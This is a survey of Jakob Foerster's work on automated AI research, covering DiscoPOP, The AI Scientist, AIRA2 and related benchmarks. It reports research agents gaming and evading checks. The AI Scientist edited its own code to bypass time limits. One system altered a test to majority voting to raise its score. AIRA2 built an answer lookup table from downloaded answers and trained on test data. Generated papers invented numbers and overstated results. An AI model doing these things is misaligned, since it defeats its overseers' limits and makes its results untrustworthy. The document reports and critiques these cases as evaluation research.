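# Jakob Foerster on automated AI research: its promise, its risks and the place of people in it

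## Foerster's work and the record of public statements

Jakob Foerster is a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford who helped to build some of the first systems that do AI research with little human help. Foerster thinks AI should do a growing share of AI research, but that people should take part in every round of it and researchers should publish their results openly. This position is in some tension with The AI Scientist (August 2024), which Foerster co-wrote and which presents a system that takes a project from idea to finished paper without human involvement. Sixteen months later, Foerster and Jason Weston, of Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory FAIR, warned against removing people from the research process. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) instead propose "co-improvement", which means building AI to do research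 together with people so that both get better at it.

Foerster leads the FLAIR research group at Oxford and rejoined FAIR part-time in September 2024. He is also founding director of the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), a publicly funded laboratory that Oxford runs with University College London and Imperial College London.

### What it means to automate AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that an image classifier would make fewer mistakes if its training discouraged overconfidence. The researcher codes the change, trains one network with it and one without, and compares their accuracy on images not used in training. The researcher then checks whether the difference is real and whether it holds for other networks, and writes a paper if the results are good enough. The results usually suggest another idea, and the researcher repeats the process.

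Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research. A research agent is a language model, with the software around it, that plans and runs experiments over many steps. Many agents cover only the middle of the research cycle. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six of them on 18 machine learning tasks, defines their job as a loop of forming hypotheses, implementing algorithms and running experiments. Other agents also write the manuscript. *FARS* (2026) presents a system of the same name that produced 166 papers on 67 topics in its first public deployment. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They found some strong work, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and recurring problems with research integrity.

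When an AI system does research on AI, the results can be used to build its next version. This is self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with no human in the loop. Weston and Foerster sort its forms by what a system can change. Ordinary training is a modest form, since an algorithm adjusts a network's internal numbers (its weights) without a person choosing them. More ambitious systems also make their own training data, judge their own answers, or rewrite the algorithms and code. Weston and Foerster place The AI Scientist in this last group. A further step is recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a more capable successor. In December 2025 they called that a "currently theoretical vision".

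Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reported in July that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. AI was already improving pieces of its own software, however, such as the code that governs how fast a model trains. Jeff Clune, who wrote The AI Scientist with Foerster and others, told Schlak that self-improving AI had about a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and a 50 percent chance within five.

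### From agents that learn together to machines that find algorithms

Foerster came to automated AI research from multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The problem changes when there are several such agents, because each one's environment shifts as the others learn. Foerster worked on this as a doctoral student at Oxford, with spells at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and then at Facebook AI Research in California. There Foerster developed the problem of zero-shot coordination, which is how an agent can cooperate with a partner it has never trained with. People are such partners, so the work already bore on how humans and AI might act together.

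A second strand of Foerster's research concerned how agents influence each other's learning. In the interview *Deep RL and the future of AI* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), he describes agents with conflicting interests, where one agent can "shape or influence the learning behaviour of others". Such an agent has to treat the way another learns as something it can predict and steer. This raises the related questions of which way of learning is best and whether a machine could find it.

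In October 2022, the AI company GoodAI gave a grant for a project that falls somewhere between the two lines of work. According to GoodAI's *Scalable Environment for Artificial Intelligence and Cumulative Culture* (2022), Foerster was to look for the simplest simulated world in which many learning agents would build up a shared culture and keep discovering new skills by interacting.

Searching for learning algorithms takes a lot of computation, since the only way to judge a candidate is to train something with it. Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that a software change, which moved the simulated world onto the same graphics chips as the agent, let an academic laboratory run experiments about 1,000 times faster. Researchers could then use a few chips to study questions that had previously required a data centre.

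*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) cites several cases in which a machine-discovered algorithm outperformed hand-designed ones, including 2022 work by Chris Lu, a member of FLAIR. These earlier searches mostly ran within a space that people had defined in advance, such as the weights of a small network or a purpose-built programming language. A language model that can write ordinary code does not need such a predefined space.

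### DiscoPOP

A newly trained language model continues text but does not reliably answer in the way people would like. Preference optimisation is one remedy. Raters mark one of two answers to each prompt as better, and further training moves the model towards the better answer. A formula called the objective, or loss function, determines how much each example changes the model. People had written all the leading formulas. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search for new ones.

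For any answer $y$ to a prompt, let $r(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to it, divided by the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The formulas in question build on a single quantity:

$$\rho = \log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)$$

$\rho$ is positive when training has raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Training minimises the average of $f(\beta\rho)$, where $\beta$ is a fixed scale and $f$ is a loss function still to be chosen. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, which falls gradually towards zero as $\rho$ grows. Another method uses $\max(0, 1-\beta\rho)$, which reaches zero and stays there.

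Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt containing several known objectives, written as code, and the score each had earned. GPT-4 proposed a new objective, also as code. An automatic test checked that the code ran and gave output of the right shape; if it failed, GPT-4 got the error message and tried again. Code that passed replaced DPO in the last training stage of a seven-billion-parameter model, with all other settings unchanged. The trained model then answered the questions in MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and GPT-4 also graded the answers out of ten. The score was added to the prompt, and GPT-4 made its next proposal. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 objectives this way.

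The refinement is easier to follow in a smaller trial on image classification. GPT-4 first proposed softening the network's target labels, a standard way to discourage overconfidence. It tuned the amount of softening, moved to a squared-error objective that did better, and then combined the two for a further gain. The best objectives also worked on other network designs and in longer training runs. This looks more like a junior researcher working through variations than like random guessing, though all the ingredients were familiar.

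The objective that gave the paper its result is called DiscoPOP:

$$f(\beta\rho) = \bigl(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\bigr)\,\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) + \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how sharply. The logistic term dominates when the model still leans towards the worse answer, and the exponential term takes over when it leans towards the better one. The blend is not convex (its curve is not a simple bowl), whereas researchers designing a loss by hand usually choose a convex one.

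DiscoPOP was a competitive new algorithm but a small advance. On MT-Bench it scored 7.916, barely above DPO's 7.888. Another discovered objective scored highest, at 7.978, but it had apparently adapted to MT-Bench, which was used to select it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which played no part in the search, that objective beat GPT-4's answers only 10.68 percent of the time, compared with 11.23 percent for DPO and 13.21 percent for DiscoPOP. The standard error on each of these win rates is about one point, and after correction for answer length, DiscoPOP (14.78 percent) was level with the publicly released DPO model (14.73 percent). DiscoPOP's clearest lead came in a length-corrected comparison with the model from before preference training, which DiscoPOP beat 65.18 percent of the time and DPO beat 63.34 percent of the time, with standard errors of about 0.3 points.

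People chose the family of formulas, the data and the benchmark for the search. GPT-4 came up with the ideas and wrote the code. People then picked DiscoPOP out of the candidates, partly because its shape was unusual.

The paper lists Foerster as one of three equal advisers, with Robert Lange of the company Sakana AI and Mihaela van der Schaar of Cambridge. Its lead authors, Chris Lu, Samuel Holt and Claudio Fanconi, are credited with equal contribution.

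### The main sources by date

Much of the record consists of papers with several authors and announcements by institutions, and readers can easily infer too much from these about Foerster's own views. In announcing a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement, Sakana AI presents DiscoPOP and The AI Scientist, both of which it worked on, as early steps towards that goal. Weston and Foerster, however, call the goal of autonomous self-improving AI "misguided". A partner's account of a joint paper is therefore weak evidence of what Foerster thinks, and even the paper itself shows only what its authors were willing to publish together.

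- August 2024: *The AI Scientist*, by Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange, Foerster, Jeff Clune and David Ha. This is a joint technical paper, good evidence of what Foerster thought worth building. It is poorer evidence of how Foerster wants research to run, because Weston and Foerster later cite it as an example of the approach they do not favour: systems that speed up the production of papers, where they would rather raise the quality of research.

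- 14 January 2025: an interview at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. These are Foerster's own words, but mostly about reinforcement learning. Foerster speaks of "moving towards automating part of the scientific process" in an answer about neuroscience. Foerster also calls open release "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term", in reply to a question about the laboratory's own algorithms, which Foerster had just distinguished from powerful generative AI. Applying the remark to research agents is reasonable, but it is a step beyond the question.

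- 18 February 2025: a 54-minute episode of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* with Foerster and Chris Lu, who was by then at OpenAI. Metacast's *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (2025) lists segments on discovering learning algorithms, on swarms of agents as an alternative to one dominant system, and on democratic control of AI. What Foerster says in the recording is first-hand. The description of Foerster as a champion of "responsible, decentralised development" is the programme's.

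- April 2025: *The AI Scientist-v2*, the successor system. The bibliography of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives Foerster as one of eight authors, so any single opinion in it is hard to assign.

- December 2025: the co-improvement paper. It has two authors and a thesis that both state as their own ("our central position"), which makes it the best source for Foerster's view of automation. The byline is FAIR's, and the acknowledgements mention that the authors wrote it with the help of AI.

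- 26 March 2026: *Nature* publishes The AI Scientist, a date that Sakana AI gives in its own history of the project. The article came out after the co-improvement paper, but the work began well before it, so the order of publication does not show Foerster returning to full automation.

- June 2026: the announcement of BOLD, which, according to Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, has £30 million of government funding. The funder, UKRI, committed about £8 million at first and tied the rest to an assessment in autumn 2026. In the signed quotation, Foerster calls for new methods of building AI, efficient and open ones that are "better aligned with human needs". The plan to train AI systems as "co-scientists" appears in the institution's own text, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026). It fits the co-improvement paper closely, and Foerster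 leads the laboratory, so Foerster very probably endorses it.

- By September 2026: BOLD's launch festival, with the latest of Foerster's statements in this list. Foerster spoke there of shared computing resources and of "developing standardised open scientific practices". The more quotable line, that BOLD's focus "is to put the human in the loop", comes from Jim Naismith, the head of Oxford's science division, as the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* makes clear. Foerster's quotation on that occasion does not mention automated research at all.

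## The AI Scientist: criticism of its quality and safety, and the answers

Foerster co-wrote papers on two versions of The AI Scientist. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents both. Critics have questioned the quality of the system's papers, the safety of running it and the load it puts on peer review. The co-authors replied jointly, and Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that employs several of them, also replied. Foerster was one of three equal advisers on the first paper, and the *Nature* article credits Foerster with "advice, feedback and writing". Foerster therefore signed the replies in the papers, though any of the co-authors may have written them.

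### From idea to finished paper

The 2024 version starts from a template that people write, with code for a small working experiment, such as training a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. People also supply one or two sample ideas. A language model then proposes new ideas one at a time, each with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility.

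To check whether ideas are new, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops those that look too much like published work. A coding assistant called Aider then edits the template to carry out the plan. If the code crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. It runs at most five experiments, taking notes and revising the plan after each one. Aider then fills in a blank conference paper section by section from the notes and plots, and further searches of the database supply the references. Finally, a separate language-model program, the automated reviewer, scores the paper.

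The system is designed to use these scores when generating the next round of ideas, so that it builds on its own findings. In their experiments, however, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews, because this was faster. The 2024 results therefore provide evidence about single projects, but little about whether the system could run a research programme in which each paper improves on the last.

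Lu and colleagues tried four language models on three topics. The best, Claude Sonnet 3.5, turned 154 ideas into 83 complete papers. The team estimated that each paper cost about $10 to $15, mostly for the language models, because the experiments were tiny.

The first version of the AI Scientist needed someone to write a new code template for every topic, and its experiments were short-sighted because each built only on the one before. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the template. The second version writes its own starting code and searches the literature while it is still drafting ideas.

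The experiments now form a tree in which each node is a script and its results. The system runs several nodes in parallel and marks as faulty any that crash or produce misleading plots. To extend the tree, it sometimes picks a faulty node to repair and otherwise builds on the one that a language model rates most promising. The search has four stages: getting a prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which matter. The best script from each stage becomes the root of the next tree. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. A paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

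### The automated reviewer

People cannot read hundreds of generated papers, so many of the claims about quality depend on the automated reviewer. It follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and combines five reviews into one decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with the actual decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. As a human benchmark, they used a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers.

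| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer of 2024, on ICLR 2022 papers | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| Automated reviewer in *Nature*, on ICLR 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on papers the conference accepted and one on papers it rejected. The automated reviewer matches people on this measure, but the two tend to err in opposite directions. The human committees rejected about half of the papers that their counterparts accepted, while the later automated reviewer would accept about half of the papers that the conference rejected. The second error is more worrying in a tool used to vouch for machine-written papers. The human and automated figures also come from different conferences, which Lu and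 colleagues acknowledge and say they could not avoid.

The same reviewer gave higher scores to papers The AI Scientist produced with newer language models, across releases from 2023 to 2025. It is plausible that the papers improve with the model, but the reviewer is lenient, so its scores are weak evidence of how good they have become. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test in which a different automated reviewer accepted none of 15 papers from the tree-search version. Those papers averaged 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness. The competitor's developers have an interest in such a result, but human readers of The AI Scientist's papers have found much the same combination of fluent writing and weak research.

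### The workshop test

In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by the tree-search version of the system to an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which collects cases in which deep learning fails to do what people hoped. The team gave the system the workshop's theme, kept the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted the papers unedited. The conference leadership and the workshop organisers agreed to the experiment beforehand, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers in the pool came from an AI system, but not which.

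One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance and placed it in roughly the top 45 percent of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised to do whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet settled how to treat fully automated work. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, where they could still have rejected the paper. They told the team that they would very probably have accepted it.

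The successful paper tested whether a network would get better at combining familiar parts in new ways if training penalised large changes in its internal representation from one step of a sequence to the next. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The reviewers appreciated the paper's clear account of a negative result but thought it explained too little about why the method should have worked. Yamada and colleagues also noted that the paper leaves unclear which part of the network the penalty applies to, that the datasets may overlap, and that some captions are inaccurate.

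Some critics might say that a workshop for negative results is an easy place to get a paper accepted. Sakana AI replies that science needs places to publish failures, because researchers tend to report only their successes. This argument defends the workshop well but the paper less well. A method can fail because the idea is wrong or because the experiment is flawed, and readers need the details missing from the paper to tell which.

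The test shows that by 2025 an AI system could write a paper that human reviewers rated as highly as typical workshop papers by people, but not how often it does so. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. Even if each of the three papers had a 70 percent chance of acceptance, there would be about a one in five chance that at most one was accepted. The result is therefore consistent with the system's papers being as good as the average submission, or much worse.

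Lu and colleagues correctly point out that without any filtering the system would have written the same three papers, alongside others and at a greater total cost. This answers the suspicion that people improved the papers. But people still chose which results deserved attention, which is a large part of research. They also checked whether the code carried out the idea correctly, and the system often gets this implementation wrong. The team also reviewed the three papers by the standards of the main conference and concluded that none was good enough.

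### An independent test

The most detailed outside evaluation is of the template version. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. A third-year computer science student set it up with a simple recommendation algorithm, one dataset of film ratings and GPT-4o as the language model. The system received two seed ideas and generated ten more.

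The AI Scientist labelled all 12 ideas as novel. At least four were known techniques, including micro-batching, which means updating a model on small groups of examples. Beel and colleagues blame the novelty check's reliance on keyword searches, which find papers without analysing their contents. In the 2024 results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had already judged 146 of its own 154 ideas to be new, and Lu and colleagues conceded at the time that language models overrate the novelty of their own ideas. The second version partly addresses this by searching the literature earlier, but a language model still judges whether an idea is new.

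Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Another was meant to compare several values of a setting but kept it fixed at 2 and never reran the baseline. The resulting paper still presented the new method as better. Another paper described a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as an energy-efficiency success, although memory use had gone up. The median paper cited five works, and one paper still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four of the seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

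Beel and colleagues compare the output to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed by the price. The seven papers cost $42 in language model fees, or $6 each, and they consider Sakana AI's figure of about $15 realistic for more complex work. On top of these fees, people spent about 3.5 hours per paper, mostly writing the template, thinking up seed ideas and checking results. Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to write a paper of similar quality.

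They tested one topic with one template, and GPT-4o was not the strongest model available. In the original experiments on diffusion models (a type of generative model), GPT-4o completed 16 papers from 51 ideas, compared with 38 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A failure rate of five in 12 is therefore no worse than the one The AI Scientist's makers had published.

Beel and colleagues also gave the automated reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine, including at least four of the accepted five. This finding is probably compatible with the leniency described above, though it looks like the opposite. In the 2024 tests the reviewer was also harsh, rejecting 76 percent of accepted papers in its raw verdicts. Lu and colleagues obtained their better figures by ignoring the verdict and counting any score of six or more as an acceptance. The reviewer's strictness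 thus depends heavily on the model and on the score its users require for acceptance.

Lu and colleagues conceded most of the criticism of The AI Scientist's quality before anyone else made it. They examined one of its generated papers closely and found that it described a result 3.3 percent worse than the baseline as an "improvement", named the wrong hardware, and gave a doubtful explanation of why the method worked. They likened the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it succeeds, and they advised readers to treat its papers as hints to follow up.

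Some faults had direct remedies. The system had invented whole tables of results when its instructions demanded analyses it had not run, and a new instruction to report only observed results stopped this. The second version added repeated runs and a model that inspects the figures. But the *Nature* article still lists naive ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's faults, and leaves open whether such systems can make great conceptual leaps. According to the article, better language models should solve much of this, and Beel and colleagues agree that the obstacles are technical rather than fundamental. The system's makers have since rebuilt it around far more capable models, so the failure rates of 2024 are a poor guide to what research agents can do now.

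### Safety and the burden on science

In some of the 2024 runs, The AI Scientist changed its own code to get around limits the researchers had set, such as the time allowed for an experiment. Lu and colleagues disclosed this themselves and conceded that they had done little to isolate the system from the computer it ran on. They advised users to run it in a container (an isolated software environment), restrict its internet access to the literature database and cap its storage. This advice is sensible because it limits the damage the program can do, but it doesn't stop the program from getting around the researchers' limits, and it protects only users who follow it.

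The 2024 paper also considers misuse and accidents beyond the computer. A system with access to automated biology laboratories might create something dangerous without its overseer intending it, and one that writes software might produce malware. The authors offer no remedy of their own, but call on the machine learning community to make aligning such systems an immediate priority. They ask for more research again in *Nature*, 19 months later.

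The burden on science is a more immediate problem, because a system can write a paper for $15 but people still need just as long to judge it. Lu and colleagues warned in 2024 that automated submissions could overwhelm reviewers. In *Nature* they add that the papers could fill the literature with noise, inflate people's credentials and reuse others' ideas without credit. Automated review, which cost 25 to 50 cents per paper in 2024, is an obvious way to keep up, but Lu and colleagues caution that widespread use could make reviews worse and introduce bias.

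Their main answer is disclosure. They want authors to label papers and reviews that are substantially the work of AI. In a March 2026 post, Sakana AI says it watermarks all its generated papers and recommends that others do the same. The workshop test followed the same approach, with permission in advance, only three submissions and a withdrawal at the end. The researchers kept to these rules, but nobody else has to. The code is public under a permissive licence, and someone padding a publication list has little reason to keep the watermark.

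Beel and colleagues recommended that venues refuse fully AI-generated manuscripts for now. They also proposed that automated studies come with a complete log of prompts, code changes and abandoned runs. Unlike a label, a log would help reviewers find errors like the setting that never changed.

The long-term hopes in the 2024 paper are in tension with these worries. The paper ends with a vision of a scientific world in which AI systems write the papers, review them and run entire conferences, though it adds that human scientists will remain important and take on more ambitious goals. Foerster has since argued, with Weston, that the quality of research matters more than the number of papers.

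### The October 2026 successor

The latest system in the line gives people a larger role. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) present it as a tool that can work alone or alongside researchers. They argue that fully autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas and tend to settle for small gains on a score. All five list Sakana AI as their affiliation, and Foerster is not among them.

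The new system separates thinking up an experiment from running it. One agent writes a plan, a checklist of conditions for a valid test, and a hypothesis that the experiment could refute. Another agent carries out the plan and must show that it met the conditions. Later stages add comparisons with simpler methods, link each claim in the paper to the data behind it, and audit the text for exaggeration. Several of these steps address faults that Beel and colleagues found in the first version.

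People chose the question for the project that Lange and colleagues sent to outside reviewers. They asked how to extend error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the standard method, backpropagation. They also set the rules, one of which barred the system from bringing backpropagation back in a hidden form. The system then worked out how to extend error diffusion from two categories to many, and reached 96.7 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Researchers applied the result to reinforcement learning, checked the code and every reference, and removed citations that did not support the text. They also changed the draft's claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that it performs on par.

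Before submission they inserted words equal to 17.5 percent of the draft's length and deleted 10.7 percent. The artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted the paper as a talk after reviewers recommended strong accept, weak reject and weak accept. The conference has a higher standard for acceptance than the 2025 workshop, but people and the system produced this paper together, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of what the system can do alone.

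Lange and colleagues also ran the system without supervision, including on 70 research projects across five tasks. They scored those papers with the automated reviewer and did not send them to outside reviewers. In a separate experiment, the system had to improve the training of a model that solves mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one of the coding agents, it also changed the test so that the model answered each question several times and the majority answer counted, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions did not require the test to stay fixed, and none of the automatic checks caught the change. Lange and colleagues found it by checking the programs by hand, and they advise researchers to inspect even results that pass every check.

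## What Foerster expects from automation, and what research agents have achieved

In January 2025, in reply to a question from Cashin-Garbutt about neuroscience, Foerster said he thought brain research had influenced AI less than people had hoped, partly because the two fields work in silos. He named three gains that AI could bring to research. First, he found it "entirely conceivable" that within a year a tool could put a neuroscience paper into terms familiar to a machine learning researcher. Second, the next big breakthrough in machine learning might come out of neuroscience, and a machine might then carry it out in a large experiment. Third, a better understanding of the brain could lead to better machine learning, which could in turn help people understand the brain. Foerster compared this loop to using computer chips to build better computers.

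Foerster has since co-written five papers that bear on these hopes, mostly on the second. They cover the research agents AIRA and AIRA2, the benchmark AIRS-Bench, a method for choosing experiments, and the self-modifying system Hyperagents. Each team included researchers at FAIR, and Foerster is listed near the end on four of the papers, where supervisors usually appear.

### Search strategy and editing steps

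People compete on the website Kaggle to build the best machine learning model for a given problem. MLE-bench turns 75 Kaggle competitions into a test for research agents, which win a bronze, silver or gold medal if their result would have placed high enough. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) used 22 of these competitions to find out which part of an agent limits its performance. Each attempt lasted 24 hours and used one H200, a high-end graphics chip.

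Toledo and colleagues divided an agent into a search policy, which decides which of its programs to work on next, and a set of operators, the editing steps that draft, debug, improve or combine programs. The leading agent at the time, AIDE, had a greedy policy: it nearly always built on its best program so far. Such a search can get stuck on an early idea, so the team combined AIDE's operators with two policies that explore more widely: Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising branches, and evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and replaces the weakest. Neither policy gave a real advantage over the greedy one.

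The operators were the limiting factor. With the new operators, a model improving a program received only earlier attempts that started from the same program, which encouraged it to try something different. A model fixing an error received the whole chain of previous fixes so that it would not undo them. With the same greedy search and language model, DeepSeek R1, the new operators raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.8 to 45.5 percent. Tree search helped a little more, and the best pairing of operators and search method reached 47.7 percent.

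The surrounding software mattered even more. AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 35.2 percent of attempts in earlier published tests, but in 45.9 percent when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own environment. Comparing two agents can therefore mislead if their developers ran them on different systems. *FML-bench* later supported the finding about search, because a simple greedy agent came close to the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do well when there were many improvements to find, and broader search when there were few.

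Toledo and colleagues also found that the agents often failed to submit their best program. Each agent chose the program that scored highest on validation data, a part of the training data held back for checking. These scores kept rising over the 24 hours while results on the real test levelled off. Choosing the final program by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

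### Research tasks without starter code

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on problems from the research literature instead of competitions. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine learning papers and include predicting the properties of molecules, forecasting time series and answering questions about text. The agent gets the problem, the data and the measure of success, but no baseline code, and it isn't told the published method or its score. It has 24 hours on one H200 GPU, and the team ran each agent at least ten times on each task.

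Because the tasks use different measures, Lupidi and colleagues convert every result to a normalised score. They first apply a logarithm to the distance between a result $s$ and the perfect score $s^{\text{opt}}$:

$$\phi(s) = -\log_{10}\lvert s - s^{\text{opt}}\rvert$$

They then place the agent between the worst result that any agent obtained on the task and the best published one:

$$\text{NS} = \frac{\phi(s^{\text{agent}})-\phi(s^{\text{worst}})}{\phi(s^{\text{published}})-\phi(s^{\text{worst}})}$$

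Suppose a perfect score is 1, the worst agent got 0.50, the published best is 0.95 and the agent being scored got 0.90. The values of $\phi$ are 0.301 for the worst agent, 1.301 for the published best and 1 for this agent. Its normalised score is (1 − 0.301) / (1.301 − 0.301), or about 0.70. On a linear scale it would be about 0.89. The logarithm makes the last few points before a perfect score count for more. The published method's error is a tenth of the worst agent's, while this agent's error is a fifth of it.

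The best of 14 agents averaged 0.402. In the example, a score of 0.40 would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.80, but the real average also counts failed attempts as zero. Only a little over half of all attempts produced a valid submission. On four tasks, at least one attempt beat the published best. One of these tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The agent reached 93.1 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the published method, which used a single model. It did this through good engineering with standard parts, training two language models and a small third model to combine their outputs. The language models in the test, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, were already well behind the best available in February 2026, so the results are better evidence of how hard the tasks are than of what agents could do at the time.

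### More computing power and a hidden test

A month later, in *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove three bottlenecks that the earlier work had identified. First, an agent with one GPU has to wait for each experiment to finish, so on demanding tasks it may test no more than 20 programs a day. Second, its validation scores are unreliable. Third, each of its operators is a single prompt, so it cannot work through a difficult error in several steps.

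AIRA2 has eight workers, each with its own GPU, which draw on a shared population of programs and start new work without waiting for one another. Each worker can inspect the data, run small trials and fix errors before submitting a program. A separate process scores the program on data whose answers the worker cannot access. AIRA2 uses another hidden portion of the data to choose the final program.

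On 30 Kaggle competitions, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 reached an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72, where 100 means first place on the leaderboard. The strongest rival, CobraAgent, reached 72.7 in 24 hours. Much of this lead comes from hardware, because the rivals used only one or two GPUs. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used as much GPU time as a one-GPU rival uses in a day, it scored 71.7, about the same as CobraAgent. With Gemini 3.0 and a single GPU, it reached only 56.8 in 24 hours, below three one-GPU rivals that used the same language model. CobraAgent won medals in 78.9 percent of its 24-hour attempts, compared with 72.2 percent for AIRA2, though AIRA2 won far more golds.

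Extra GPUs helped only because the workers shared what they found. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues made all eight workers start from scratch each time, the system improved quickly and then stalled at the level a single GPU reached more slowly.

The hidden test was just as important. The Gemini 3.0 version scored 71.8 at 24 hours with it and kept improving, but scored only 56.8 without it and did no better at 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the plateau in the earlier work came mostly from noisy and faulty scoring, such as a bug that gives a program a perfect validation score, and much less from true overfitting. This is encouraging for automated research because people can build better scoring.

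AIRA2 showed what looks a good deal like research judgement in a competition to predict magnetic interactions between atoms. It gave its model an extra quantity to learn, and the score dropped. A greedy agent would probably have abandoned the idea. AIRA2 found from the logs that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model was still improving. It then trained a larger model for longer and won a bronze medal, and later refinements brought gold. No other agent in the comparison had won a medal on this task.

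### Records and shortcuts

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, with eight GPUs for about 72 hours instead of one for 24. It beat the published best on 11 of the 20 tasks. The team then read all the solution code and found that five of the 11 results depended on unfair advantages:

- On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the answers from a public repository and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, where the published best was 0.78.
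- On a pronoun task, it trained on the very examples that served as the test.
- On a programming task, it used a model that had probably seen the test problems during its own training.
- On two tasks that compare sentences, it chose models that other people had already trained for nearly the same job.

Many human engineers would make the last choice too, and it breaks no rule, but the score then reflects the earlier training more than the agent's own research. The lookup table, however, was cheating, and nobody had told the agent to cheat. Hiding the answers inside the test did not prevent this, because copies were available online.

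The other six results held up. AIRA2 reduced the published error by 8 to 29 percent on four molecular tasks and by 10 percent on a ride-sharing demand forecast, and it raised accuracy on a second pronoun task by 6 percent. For some molecules, it calculated physical quantities from the atoms' positions and used them to help the network. Nothing else in these papers comes as close to Foerster's hope of carrying knowledge from one field to another. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the methods as skilled "Kaggle-style" optimisation, not fundamental breakthroughs.

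### Choosing which experiment to run

An agent can propose experiments much faster than it can run them. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), with Foerster as one of two equal supervisors, tested whether a language model can pick the promising ones before running them. The agent writes 15 candidate programs at each step. The language model compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. In a second version, the model first gets five minutes for small pilot experiments.

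On AIRS-Bench the unaided agent averaged 0.684. Choosing among candidates by reading alone raised this to 0.711, and pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. With either method, the agent matched its unaided 24-hour result in about 15 hours. Running all 15 candidates every time and keeping the best would have given 0.748 if that time didn't count toward the limit. The gains are modest: a run with either method had about a 59 percent chance of beating an unaided run on a random task, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50 percent. The unaided agent, which used a newer language model and AIRA2's hidden scoring, already scored well above February's best of 0.402, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the scale depends on the worst result in each set of runs.

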